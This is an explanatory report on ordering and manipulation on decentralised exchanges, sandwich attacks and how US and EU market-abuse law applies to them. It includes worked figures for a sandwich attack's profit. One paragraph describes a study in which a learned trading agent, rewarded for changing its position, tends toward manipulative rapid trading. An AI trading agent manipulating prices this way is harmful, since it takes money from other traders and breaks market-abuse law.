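# Front-running and manipulation on decentralised exchanges, market-abuse law, and the monitoring of AI trading agents

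## How trades are ordered and executed on a public blockchain

A decentralised exchange (DEX) is a trading venue that runs as a set of programs on a public blockchain such as Ethereum or Solana, with no operator holding customers' assets. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in matching copies and update in batches of transactions called blocks. On a public chain, anyone may read the ledger and send transactions to it. A stock exchange handles incoming orders under a fixed rule, usually by price and then by time of arrival, but on most public chains a private party arranges the transactions in each block and can make money from how it arranges them.

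The power to decide the order of trades has led to practices that securities law punishes in other markets, such as trading ahead of other people's orders. Many of these practices leave a record that anyone can inspect. Courts and regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are still working out how far market-abuse law applies to them. Programs built on machine-learning models now trade on the same exchanges, and it can be hard to say who is responsible for their trades or what anyone intended.

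### The pool and its price

Most DEXs are automated market makers (AMMs), which are programs that use a formula to set prices for trades against a pool of two or more assets. The best-known formula is the constant-product rule, x·y = k. For example, a pool might hold ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for one US dollar. Here x is the amount of ETH in the pool, y is the amount of USDC, and k stays constant through every trade, ignoring fees. When a buyer pays d USDC into the pool, the ETH reserve falls to x′, where x′(y + d) = x·y, and the buyer receives the difference, x − x′.

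Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so that k is 2 billion and the quoted price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. A buyer pays in 20,000 USDC. The pool now holds 2,020,000 USDC, so its ETH reserve must fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,020,000 = 990.10, and the buyer receives about 9.90 ETH. The same money would have bought 10 ETH at the original quoted price, but the purchase itself moved the price, so the buyer paid an average of 2,020 USDC per ETH. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows that a payment of d into a reserve of y multiplies the quoted price by (1 + d/y)², which here is 1.01², a rise of 2.01%.

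A second buyer who pays the same amount straight afterwards does worse:

| | ETH in pool | USDC in pool | Quoted price (USDC per ETH) | ETH received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000.00 | 2,000,000 | 2,000.00 | |
| After the first purchase | 990.10 | 2,020,000 | 2,040.20 | 9.90 |
| After the second purchase | 980.39 | 2,040,000 | 2,080.80 | 9.71 |

The two buyers sent identical orders, but the one in second place received 0.19 ETH less, worth nearly 400 USDC. A buyer can therefore gain by paying for an earlier place in the queue.

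Users protect themselves with a slippage tolerance, which sets the worst price they will accept before the trade is cancelled. If the first buyer expects 9.90 ETH and sets a tolerance of 1%, the transaction carries a minimum of 9.80 ETH. If someone else's 10,000 USDC purchase lands first, the buyer still gets 9.803 ETH and the trade goes through. If a 20,000 USDC purchase lands first, the pool could deliver only 9.71 ETH, so the program undoes the trade and the buyer loses only the network fee. A loose tolerance lets other traders profit at the user's expense by trading first. According to Helius' *Solana MEV*, users on Solana at one time almost always received exactly the worst price they had agreed to. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) describes a user of the lending service Aave who accepted very high slippage on one swap in March 2026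 and lost about $50 million. Another trader paid $34 million in fees for the place directly behind that swap.

Some DEXs, such as Hyperliquid, which runs on its own chain, keep an order book instead of a pool. A trader posts a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell a stated amount at a stated price or better, and the order rests in the book until someone accepts it or the trader withdraws it. An AMM has no resting orders of this kind, and its quoted price moves only when somebody trades. In an order book, traders also react to orders that never trade. Whoever sequences the orders keeps that power even under a rule of "best price first, then earliest", because the sequence they choose determines which order counts as earliest.

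### From the wallet to the block

Wallet software or a trading website drafts a transaction that specifies the pool, the payment of 20,000 USDC, the minimum of 9.80 ETH the buyer will accept and the fee offered, and the buyer signs it with a private key. On Ethereum the fee consists of a base fee, which the network destroys, and a priority fee, which goes to whoever assembles the block. Nobody can alter the transaction's terms once it is signed, but the signature does not guarantee the trade a place in a block or determine its position there.

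The software also chooses where to send the transaction, usually by default. Traditionally, it sends the transaction to one node, which passes it to neighbouring nodes, which pass it on in turn. The transaction then waits in the public mempool, the set of transactions that users have sent but that are not yet in a block. Anyone who runs a node can read it there. In a trade that Duschang traces in *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*, the order was in the mempool for ten seconds, ample time for a program to react.

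A decentralised network cannot know the order in which people sent their transactions. *Is Data Available in the EL Mempool?* explains that each node has its own partial view of the mempool, and that the speed of light alone makes views differ between Europe and other continents. Two nodes can receive the same two trades in opposite orders without either being faulty. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) that the root cause of the problem is that a decentralised system can hardly produce a precise timestamp that cannot be manipulated. A chain can still order transactions by arrival time, as Tron does, but the time that counts is when the block's proposer first sees the transaction. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that traders then race to reach the proposer.

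Most trading on Ethereum no longer goes through the public mempool. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that 92% of DEX volume has gone through private mempools in recent months. A private channel sends the transaction directly to the firms that assemble blocks, without showing it to the public. An order-flow auction is a variant in which the operator shows pending trades, in whole or in part, to selected traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately after them. The user gets part of the winning bid, and operators reject bids to trade ahead of the user. Both methods reduce the number of parties who can see the trade, but do not eliminate the need for trust. According to Heimbach and colleagues, users of a private channel must trust the block builders, and users of an auction must also trust its operator and the bidding traders.

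Searchers are traders, usually running bots, who watch the pending transactions they can see for chances to profit from the sequence in which transactions are executed. When a searcher finds one, it submits a bundle, which is a short list of transactions in a fixed sequence, and offers a payment to have it included in a block. The bundle may contain the user's trade along with the searcher's own. Competition is so strong that, according to ESMA, searchers often pay out 90% or more of their revenue for inclusion.

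The builder decides. It collects bundles, private transactions and the contents of the public mempool, and from these it assembles a complete block, choosing what goes in and in which sequence so as to make the block worth as much as possible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe the next steps. Each builder submits its block with a bid to a relay, an intermediary that both sides trust. The relay checks that the block is valid and forwards only the header of the best one, a cryptographic fingerprint that commits the builder to the contents without revealing them. The proposer, the validator whose turn it is in that twelve-second slot, signs the header that pays most. Only then does the relay release the full block for publication. (Validators are the participants who lock up ETH as security for the right to propose and vote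 on blocks.)

A proposer who uses this system therefore chooses among finished blocks and cannot reorder the trades inside them. ethPandaOps' *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (2026) supports this with data on 1.29 million blocks. The study measured how often a well-paying public transaction missed a block that had room for it. The rate ranged from 0.13% to 4.37% among the busiest builders, but no proposer stood out persistently once the study adjusted for each proposer's choice of builder. A missed transaction is weak evidence of intent, since the builder may never have received it. Relays can refuse whole blocks, and some will not pass on any block that involves addresses under US sanctions.

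A proposer can also regain full control over the order of transactions by building a block alone. However, *Expanding Mempool Perspectives* points out that such a proposer sees only the public mempool and so forgoes most of the income.

The network occasionally drops a newly published block in favour of a rival, which makes the private transactions in the dropped block public while they are still pending. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 trades that attackers exploited after they were exposed in this way. A block becomes final roughly thirteen minutes after publication, when validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for it.

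### Ethereum's builders at the end of 2026

Descriptions of this system from 2025 are still accurate about the roles but mostly out of date about who fills them. Relays delivered 92.9% of the blocks that ethPandaOps examined between January and July 2026, about the same proportion as a year or two earlier, but the builders have changed. Zhang and colleagues report that Titan and Beaverbuild together built 87.7% of blocks in September 2024. Beaverbuild has since retired its own builder and joined BuilderNet, a shared project that assembles blocks inside secure hardware, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or rearrange the pending trades. By Duschang's count, BuilderNet held 26% of the market earlier in 2026. On one recent day, the live dashboard MEV Watch showed it at 10.7%, behind Titan at 53.3% and a newcomer, Quasar, at 20.6%.

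Titan is more dominant than its share of blocks suggests. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) reports that Titan keeps 80 to 85% of the surplus that all builders retain after paying proposers, before any refunds to the traders who supply them with transactions. Rosenmayr and Samadi work for Greenfield, an investor in Titan's parent company, though their figures come from public chain data. They attribute Titan's share to exclusive supply. Five of the seven largest payers of priority fees appeared to send their transactions to only one builder, and four of those five used Titan. In practice, a handful of firms therefore control the ordering of trades on Ethereum, and the most valuable trades go to Titan.

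The relay's role is due to shrink. In July 2025, ESMA called a version of the system inside Ethereum's own protocol "a distant prospect". It is now the main item in an upgrade named *Glamsterdam*, under which the protocol would manage the exchange of blocks for payment without a trusted go-between. The upgrade went live on one test network on 6 October 2026. The Ethereum Foundation then postponed the next test, on a network called Hoodi, according to its *Protocol Announcements*. Developers have since set that test for 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The upgrade has no date for the main network. Builders will still choose the order of trades after it takes effect.

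### Solana and second-layer networks

Solana has no public mempool. Users' software forwards each transaction to the leader, the validator in charge of the current slot. Helius' *Solana's Gulf Stream* explains that the leader changes every four slots on a schedule that all nodes know in advance. For those slots the leader has what Helius elsewhere calls a "temporary monopoly" over ordering. Outsiders see less than on Ethereum's public route, but the application that sent a trade and several validators, including upcoming leaders, may see it before it executes. Many leaders use specialised software to build their blocks. One such system, the Block Assembly Marketplace, orders transactions inside secure hardware. Validators with roughly a third of Solana's stake were using it by June 2026, according to Solana Compass' *BAM (Block Assembly Marketplace)*.

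Second-layer networks such as Base and Arbitrum process trades separately from Ethereum and record the results on it, which makes them cheaper to use. Each relies on a sequencer to order transactions, usually a single server that the network's developer runs. ESMA describes the usual rule as first come, first served. A single server means there is one queue, as on a stock exchange, and outsiders cannot see it. Users therefore depend on the operator's honesty and on sound software, and a fault on Base once leaked pending transactions. *Boost+* (2026) reports that Base and Unichain, another second-layer network, now run the queue and the block builder in secure hardware.

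### The kinds of extractable value

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from inserting, leaving out or reordering transactions in a block. Researchers coined the term in 2020 as "miner extractable value", because miners then produced Ethereum's blocks. ESMA sorts MEV by strategy into arbitrage, liquidation and front-running.

Arbitrage exploits a difference in price between venues. After the purchase of ETH for 20,000 USDC, the example pool quotes 2,040 USDC per ETH. If ETH still trades at 2,000 elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy 9.90 ETH there for 19,802 USDC and sell it to the pool for 20,000. This earns 198 USDC before fees and returns the pool to its old price. Only the first arbitrageur to trade makes this gain, so arbitrageurs pay to be placed right after the purchase. When both venues are on the same chain, the arbitrageur can buy and sell in one transaction, and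 the program undoes both trades if either fails, which leaves almost no risk. When the other venue is a conventional crypto exchange, one trade may go through without the other. This riskier form makes up 70 to 85% of the DEX volume that Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute to MEV.

Lending programs let people borrow against crypto-assets deposited as collateral. An oracle, a service that supplies outside data to the chain, reports the collateral's value. If that value falls below a threshold, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral worth more than the repayment. This process, called liquidation, keeps the lending program solvent. People race to liquidate loans because each reward goes to whoever acts first.

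Front-running means trading ahead of another person's order because one knows about it. If a searcher sees the order to buy ETH with 20,000 USDC and spends the same amount first, the searcher gets the 9.90 ETH, and the original buyer gets 9.71 ETH or has the trade cancelled. ESMA describes two variants. In one, the attacker fills the block with high-fee transactions so that the victim's transaction doesn't fit. In the other, called a sandwich attack, the attacker buys just before the victim and sells just after.

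Arbitrage brings prices into line and liquidation protects lenders, while front-running takes money from a particular user and provides no benefit in return. These categories can be hard to apply, because the ledger records a high priority fee but not whether the trader paid it to get ahead of someone or was only in a hurry. ESMA also reports a division between profits that need only the public state of the chain and those that need outside information, such as a price on another exchange or the contents of a private mempool. This division is similar to the distinction between public and private information in insider-trading law.

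The bots behind most of this activity follow fixed rules. For example, a programmer writes a rule that the bot buys in one pool and sells in another when the price difference exceeds the fees, and anyone who reads the code can see what the bot will do and why. An AI trading agent is a system built on a learned model that chooses and sends trades without a person approving each one. Its deployer, the person or firm that sets it running, supplies funds and a goal, and the model determines the method. Aldridge defines such agents by the reward they maximise and does not specify their strategy, which emerges from that reward. One type of agent in that study represents a manipulator. Its designer does not instruct it to manipulate, but gives it a bonus for changing its position and sets it to put little weight on later results, and these two settings favour rapid buying and selling. Fixed-rule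 bots and AI agents both send signed transactions from an address, and a transaction does not necessarily show which of them chose the trade.

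## What market-abuse law forbids and how it is enforced

Market abuse covers insider dealing, front-running, price manipulation and related conduct. Legislators have divided it into separate offences, and a regulator or prosecutor must prove every element of the offence they charge. Common elements are the conduct itself, a duty the trader owed to someone, deception, an effect on price, and a state of mind. Few offences require all five, and whether an offence can apply to a bot on a public chain depends largely on which ones it requires.

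In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers shares, bonds and other investments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives. That act also covers ordinary sales of commodities, but only for fraud and manipulation. The Department of Justice can prosecute wilful violations of either statute as crimes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body that most US brokerage firms must join, writes further rules for its members.

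In the EU, national regulators enforce the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) for financial instruments such as shares and derivatives. Since 30 December 2024 they have also enforced the market-abuse title of the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which covers many other crypto-assets. The UK kept its own version of MAR when it left the EU, and it also has older criminal offences of insider dealing and of creating misleading impressions.

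| Offence | Conduct | Duty | Deception | Effect on price | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act 9(a)(1): wash and matched trades | Trades with no change of real owner, or prearranged matching orders | None | False appearance of activity is the aim | Not needed | Purpose of creating that appearance |
| Exchange Act 9(a)(2): manipulation by trading | A series of trades | None | No separate element | Active trading or a price move | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
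| Exchange Act 10(b) and Rule 10b-5: fraud | A scheme, false statement or deceptive act connected with a securities trade | Only where the deception is silence | Needed | Not needed | Intent; most courts accept recklessness |
| The same rule: insider trading | Trading on important non-public information | Owed to shareholders or to the information's source | Secret breach of the duty | Not needed | As above |
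| Commodity Exchange Act: spoofing | A bid or offer on a CFTC-registered venue | None | No separate element | Not needed | Intent to cancel before execution |
| Commodity Exchange Act: wash sales | Offsetting trades in futures, options or swaps | None | The trade is a sham | Not needed | Intent to avoid a genuine market position |
| Commodity Exchange Act: price manipulation | Conduct able to influence a price | None | Not needed | An artificial price that the accused caused (not for attempts) | Specific intent |
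| CFTC Rule 180.1: fraud | As Rule 10b-5, for commodities, futures and swaps | As Rule 10b-5 | Needed | Not needed | Intent or recklessness |
| FINRA Rule 5270: front-running | Trading ahead of an imminent large order | Applies only to FINRA members and their staff | Not needed | Not needed | Having the non-public information |
| MAR 8 and 14: insider dealing | Using inside information to trade, or to cancel or change an order | None | Not needed | Information likely to move the price significantly | Outsiders must know, or ought to know, what they have |
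| MAR 12 and 15: manipulation | Trades or orders that send false signals or fix an artificial price; deceptive devices; false information | None | Only for some forms | A likely effect is enough | None stated for trades; "knew or ought to have known" for false information |
| MiCA 89: insider dealing | As MAR | None | Not needed | As MAR | As MAR |
| MiCA 91: manipulation | As MAR, without the separate ban on falsifying benchmarks | None | Only for some forms | A likely effect is enough | As MAR |

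### Intent, deception and duty in US law

Section 10(b) prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks the SEC's rules. Rule 10b-5, the main rule under it, covers schemes to defraud, misleading statements about important facts, and any practice that operates as a fraud. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires scienter, the intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Congress gave the CFTC a similar power in 2010, and the CFTC modelled its Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5, adding the words "intentionally or recklessly".

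The older offence of manipulating a commodity price is harder to prove. The CFTC must show that an artificial price existed and that the accused could influence the price, intended to make it artificial, and caused it to be so. An artificial price is one that does not reflect legitimate supply and demand. According to *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale, prosecutors struggle most to prove artificiality when the effect on the price was brief or obscured by other trading. On an automated market maker, it is also hard to prove because any purchase moves the price. A 20,000 USDC purchase from the example pool raises the quoted price by 2% regardless of who makes it or why, so the movement alone cannot show that the new price is artificial.

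US courts also disagree about traders who distort a price through genuine purchases and sales, with no false statement and no sham counterparty. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the trader's purpose can make such trades manipulative. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, decided the same year, the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, required proof that the trader had put false information into the market or created a false impression of activity. The disagreement matters for sandwich attacks on a DEX because all the trades in them are real.

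The main obstacle in cases about information is having to show that the trader broke a duty. US law does not generally prohibit trading on better information than the other side has. Such trading becomes fraud when the trader breaks a duty to the shareholders of the company concerned or to the person who supplied the information in confidence. Prosecutors call the second kind of fraud misappropriation.

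The case of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading, shows how demanding that version is. A corporate client planned to convert the proceeds of a sale into about £2.25 billion at a benchmark rate set at 3 p.m. Johnson's desk bought pounds beforehand, the rate peaked at 3 p.m., and the bank earned about $7 million. A jury convicted Johnson of wire fraud, the general federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. The jury had heard two theories of the crime, and the Supreme Court later invalidated one of them in another case.

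The conviction could still have stood on misappropriation. According to WilmerHale, the government needed to prove a relationship of trust, confidential information passed within it, secret use of that information in a way that could harm the client, and fraudulent intent. The bank had expressly disclaimed any fiduciary duty, and the trader who carried out the order had done so in the normal way. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, called the misappropriation case "so weak" that a jury would probably not have agreed on it, and overturned the conviction. If a bank's own client could not clearly establish a duty, a user whose order a stranger reads in the public mempool is in a much weaker position.

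FINRA Rule 5270 avoids this problem by binding brokers directly. A FINRA member may not trade a security, or a related instrument such as an option, when it has important non-public information about an imminent block trade, generally one of 10,000 shares or more. The ban lasts until the information is public or stale. FINRA does not have to prove fraud. The rule has exceptions, such as for trades that help to fill the customer's order, and it does not bind anyone outside the brokerage industry.

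Deception is also difficult to prove when the counterparty is a program. Avraham Eisenberg borrowed over $100 million in crypto-assets from Mango Markets, a decentralised trading and lending platform, after driving up the price of the token behind the collateral. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud despite a jury's guilty verdict. Mango Markets had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, so the judge found insufficient evidence that Eisenberg had made any false representation to it. The judge still found that Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price, which depended on purchases on three other platforms. The absence of platform rules can therefore defeat a charge of deceiving the platform without making the manipulation lawful.

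Spoofing can be proved without showing deception or an effect on price. The ban depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, and recklessness is not enough. It covers only orders on, or subject to the rules of, an exchange or similar body registered with the CFTC. The wash-sale ban applies only to certain products and does not cover an ordinary sale of tokens for immediate delivery.

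### The European prohibitions

EU law does not require an insider dealer to have breached a duty. Under the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), inside information is precise, non-public information about an issuer or a financial instrument that would probably have a significant effect on prices if it became public. Anyone who trades on it commits insider dealing, including a person who came across it by chance, if that person knows or ought to know that it is inside information. It is also an offence to recommend a trade based on such information, or to disclose it outside the normal course of one's work. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes (2024), in *Crypto-Asset Market Abuse Under EU MiCA*, call this a "parity-of-information" approach and note that the US prohibition is narrower.

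The manipulation rules are also wider. Article 12 of MAR covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that holds a price at an artificial level. One listed example is orders placed by algorithmic or high-frequency strategies that disrupt a venue or make genuine orders harder to identify. A trader can escape liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with a market practice that the regulator accepts. The regulator does not need to prove intent to impose a fine, which makes the test more workable than scienter for a program whose purpose nobody can establish. A separate directive requires member states to treat serious intentional abuse as a crime.

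MiCA repeats most of these prohibitions for crypto-assets that are not financial instruments. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes argue that its market-abuse title applies to decentralised finance, which people often assume lies outside MiCA. The title covers acts by "any person" and any transaction, whether or not it takes place on a trading platform, but the token must be admitted to trading on a platform that MiCA regulates, or someone must have requested its admission. Manipulating such a token on a DEX can be an offence, even outside the EU. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes suggest that regulators should still need a genuine link to the EU, such as a likely effect on prices there.

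The admission condition leaves a gap, because anyone can create a token and open a pool for it on a DEX without asking a regulated platform to list it. MAR expressly addresses unlisted instruments that affect listed ones, but MiCA does not. A regulator could still argue that manipulating an unlisted token to move a listed one is manipulation of the listed token. MiCA also excludes tokens that are genuinely unique.

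MiCA is stricter than MAR in some respects. It omits MAR's protection for certain legitimate behaviour by people who hold inside information, including those whose only inside information is their own plans. For example, in a crypto project that lets token holders vote on decisions, a holder with enough votes to settle the result could commit insider dealing under MiCA by trading before the vote.

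MiCA explicitly addresses front-running only for service firms. For a firm that executes clients' orders, information about a pending order can count as inside information, and the firm must prevent its employees from misusing it. It is uncertain whether such information also counts as inside information for anyone else who learns of a non-public order. The general definition seems wide enough to include it, but that reading would make the special provision for firms redundant.

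### Security, commodity or neither

A token's classification matters most in the United States, where it determines which statute applies and how much of it. If the token is a security, the SEC can use sections 9(a) and 10(b), and brokers who deal in it come under FINRA's rules. If it is a commodity, the CFTC can pursue price manipulation, and fraud under Rule 180.1, even in ordinary sales. But the bans on spoofing and wash sales do not cover an ordinary swap of ether for USDC in a pool, and the CFTC does not supervise the venues where such sales take place. More of the statute applies to derivatives on the same token, such as perpetual futures, which track a price and never expire.

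Some tokens may be neither securities nor commodities, and prosecutors then charge wire fraud instead. They did so with Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs, or unique digital items), who bought items before the marketplace featured them on its homepage and sold them after the price rose. In July 2025 the Second Circuit vacated his wire-fraud conviction. It held that confidential business information is property under the wire-fraud statute only if it has commercial value to the business, and the evidence on that point was inconclusive. One judge dissented in part, objecting that earlier decisions had not required commercial value.

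The usual test for a security comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), where the Supreme Court held that an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC issued a joint interpretation of how this test applies to crypto-assets (SEC and CFTC, 2026). Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC release interpretation on application of federal securities laws* explains that it sorts tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and digital securities. The first three, and some stablecoins, are not themselves securities. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* adds that the interpretation gives 18 major cryptocurrencies as examples of digital commodities and, unlike earlier staff guidance, binds both agencies.

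A digital commodity can still come under securities law if a seller offers it as part of an investment contract. The same token may therefore be subject to SEC rules in a fundraising sale but not in a later trade between strangers. The interpretation does not change the statutes, and future commissioners could replace it.

Congress has tried to settle the question with the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which would formally divide oversight of crypto-assets between the two agencies, according to Finance Magnates' *CLARITY Act Draft Gets Green Light in Senate*. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On 22 July 2026, Senate Republicans published a text that merged the work of two committees, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The bill failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September. It needed 60 votes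 and received 49, with 50 against, as four Republicans joined all the Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Daodu considers a revised Democratic bill next year more likely than passage before the deadline (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, had already prepared for a stalemate. In August he told staff to explore rules for crypto markets under the agency's existing powers, according to Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026). For now, the old statutes and the March interpretation govern trading on a DEX.

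### Trades that the commodities statute exempts

A case about the limits of the Commodity Exchange Act, *Phillips v. United States*, No. 25-1237, reached the Supreme Court in 2026. Neil Phillips ran a hedge fund, Glen Point Capital, which held an option that would pay out if the US dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand. On 26 December 2017 Phillips, who was in South Africa, had a Japanese bank's Singapore desk trade until the exchange rate crossed that level. A New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025.

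The trades that moved the rate were spot trades, meaning exchanges of currency for prompt delivery. The statute exempts most foreign-currency transactions under a provision Congress adopted in 1974 at the Treasury's request. The option was a swap, a type of derivative that the statute covers. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fisher, Hecker and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to decide whether exempt trades can support a prosecution because they affected a covered contract. They argued that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had refused to allow such prosecutions when the government presented exempt transactions as part of a wider scheme. They warned that the ruling they were challenging would undo a choice Congress had kept to for fifty years.

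Their other question was about the statute's territorial reach, which covers swap activity abroad only if it has a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce. The Second Circuit had found that connection in two US institutions, Morgan Stanley, which wrote the option, and JPMorgan, the fund's prime broker (the bank through which it dealt). Fisher and colleagues objected that Phillips had dealt only with foreign entities and did not know that an American bank stood behind the option. *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the appeals court rejected a broader government argument as overreach. Prosecutors had also relied on a New York computer that matched the trades and a US server that stored copies of messages.

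The government did not defend the ruling before the Supreme Court. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) gave up the right to respond unless the justices asked for a response. The Court denied the petition without comment on 22 June (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). A denial expresses no view on the merits, although Lambert writes that the Court "fully backed" the conviction. The Second Circuit's decision remains binding on federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and any conflict with the Fifth Circuit remains unresolved.

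The currency exemption does not cover ether or most other tokens, so the decision does not directly apply to them. Its reasoning could still matter on a DEX, where a trader may buy a token in one pool to move the price that an oracle passes to a derivatives program. If the statute turned out not to cover the purchase itself, prosecutors in New York could build their case on the derivative. The territorial ruling may help defendants, however. Computers in many countries, including the United States, hold copies of every trade on a public chain, and that connection resembles the stored messages that the court found insufficient.

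### The five links of enforcement

Enforcement in ordinary markets depends on a rule, an identified trader, a firm obliged to monitor trading, evidence of intent, and someone to sanction. The rule must cover the asset, the venue and the conduct. Phillips nearly fell outside the rule because the trades were in a market that the statute largely does not cover.

Regulators can usually identify the trader because customers reach a stock exchange through a broker, who must check their identity. In the United States, brokers and exchanges send the history of each stock order to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which links the order to a customer account. EU investment firms report their trades to regulators by the end of the next working day. Each report includes identifiers for the buyer, the seller, and the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision.

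Firms that must monitor trading usually see suspicious patterns before regulators do. US exchanges monitor their own markets, and FINRA requires brokers to supervise their staff and accounts. Article 16 of MAR requires trading venues, and anyone who arranges or executes trades professionally, to run systems that detect abuse. They must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. MiCA places a similar duty on some crypto businesses. Monitoring by these firms matters because they can connect orders that look harmless separately, and they risk a penalty if they ignore suspicious patterns.

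Evidence of intent tends to come from messages. In the Phillips case, according to Lambert, the damning evidence was chat messages to the Japanese bank about needing a trade below 12.50. Without such messages, investigators infer intent from trading patterns, such as repeatedly cancelling large orders just after a small order on the other side has filled. EU regulators can fine traders for false signals without proving intent, but prosecutors there must prove it in a criminal case.

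The last requirement for enforcement is a person or firm that has something to lose and is within a court's reach. Knowing violations of the Commodity Exchange Act carry up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and Phillips received that fine and two years' probation. Under MAR, the maximum fine regulators can impose for insider dealing or manipulation must be at least €5 million for individuals, and at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for companies. Eisenberg's case failed on this last requirement, although it met most of the others. Four days after the trades, Eisenberg publicly described them as a "highly profitable trading strategy", so the trader's identity and purpose were fairly clear. The judge agreed that there had been manipulation but vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that any of it took place in New York.

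## Front-running and sandwich attacks

On a DEX, front-running is usually a sandwich attack, in which the attacker trades both before and after the victim. All the trades are real and publicly visible on the ledger. The legal rules against front-running mainly concern brokers who trade ahead of their own clients. It is much less clear whether the law also covers a stranger who pays for a better place in the queue, and this depends partly on how the attacker learned of the order.

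### A sandwich in the example pool

This example uses the same pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and ignores fees for now. A searcher sees a pending order to buy ETH with 20,000 USDC and places a purchase of the same size before it and a sale after it.

| | USDC | ETH | Quoted price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | | 2,000.00 |
| Attacker buys | pays 20,000 | receives 9.90 | 2,040.20 |
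| Victim buys | pays 20,000 | receives 9.71 | 2,080.80 |
| Attacker sells | receives 20,396 | pays 9.90 | 2,039.40 |

The attacker gains 396 USDC, and the victim receives 9.71 ETH instead of 9.90. The missing 0.19 ETH stays in the pool, and the attacker takes out its value in USDC. Afterwards the pool's price is 2,039 USDC per ETH, almost the same as the 2,040 it would have been if the victim had traded alone.

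The victim's purchase raises the quoted price by about 2% while the attacker holds ETH bought for 20,000 USDC, so the attacker gains about 400 USDC. If the attacker spends a USDC, the victim spends v and the pool holds y, the gain is roughly 2av/y. A larger first purchase therefore earns more, until it pushes the price past the victim's slippage tolerance and the victim's trade fails.

This attack only just succeeds at a tolerance of 2%. The victim expected 9.901 ETH, so the minimum is 9.703 ETH, slightly below the 9.707 ETH the victim receives. At a tolerance of 1%, the minimum is 9.802 ETH, so the program undoes the victim's purchase. ESMA notes that an attacker who puts both trades in one bundle runs no execution risk, because an unsuccessful bundle has no effect.

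A 1% tolerance limits the user's loss but does not prevent the attack. The attacker can still profit by cutting the first purchase to 10,000 USDC, which leaves the victim with 9.803 ETH and earns the attacker about 199 USDC. With a very loose tolerance, the user can lose most of the trade's value. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who tried to swap 220,000 USDC for another dollar token in March 2025 and received only about 5,000 after a sandwich attack.

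Most pools charge a fee on each trade, so the attacker pays it twice. With a fee rate φ, a payment of d buys x(1 − φ)d ÷ (y + (1 − φ)d) ETH. At 0.3%, each of the attacker's trades costs about 60 USDC in fees, and the profit falls from 396 to about 274 USDC. At 1%, the same attack loses about 8 USDC. Fees cost the attacker about 2φa in total, so the attack is profitable only if v/y is greater than φ. In this pool, with a 0.3% fee, orders below about 6,000 USDC are not worth attacking. The attacker must also pay for the place in the block, and one who pays 90% of the 274 USDC for it keeps about 27.

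ESMA describes a variant in which the attacker has deposited assets in the pool. The attacker withdraws the deposit just before the victim's trade, which makes the pool shallower and the victim's price worse. The attacker then puts the deposit back and trades at the new price.

### Finding sandwiches in block data

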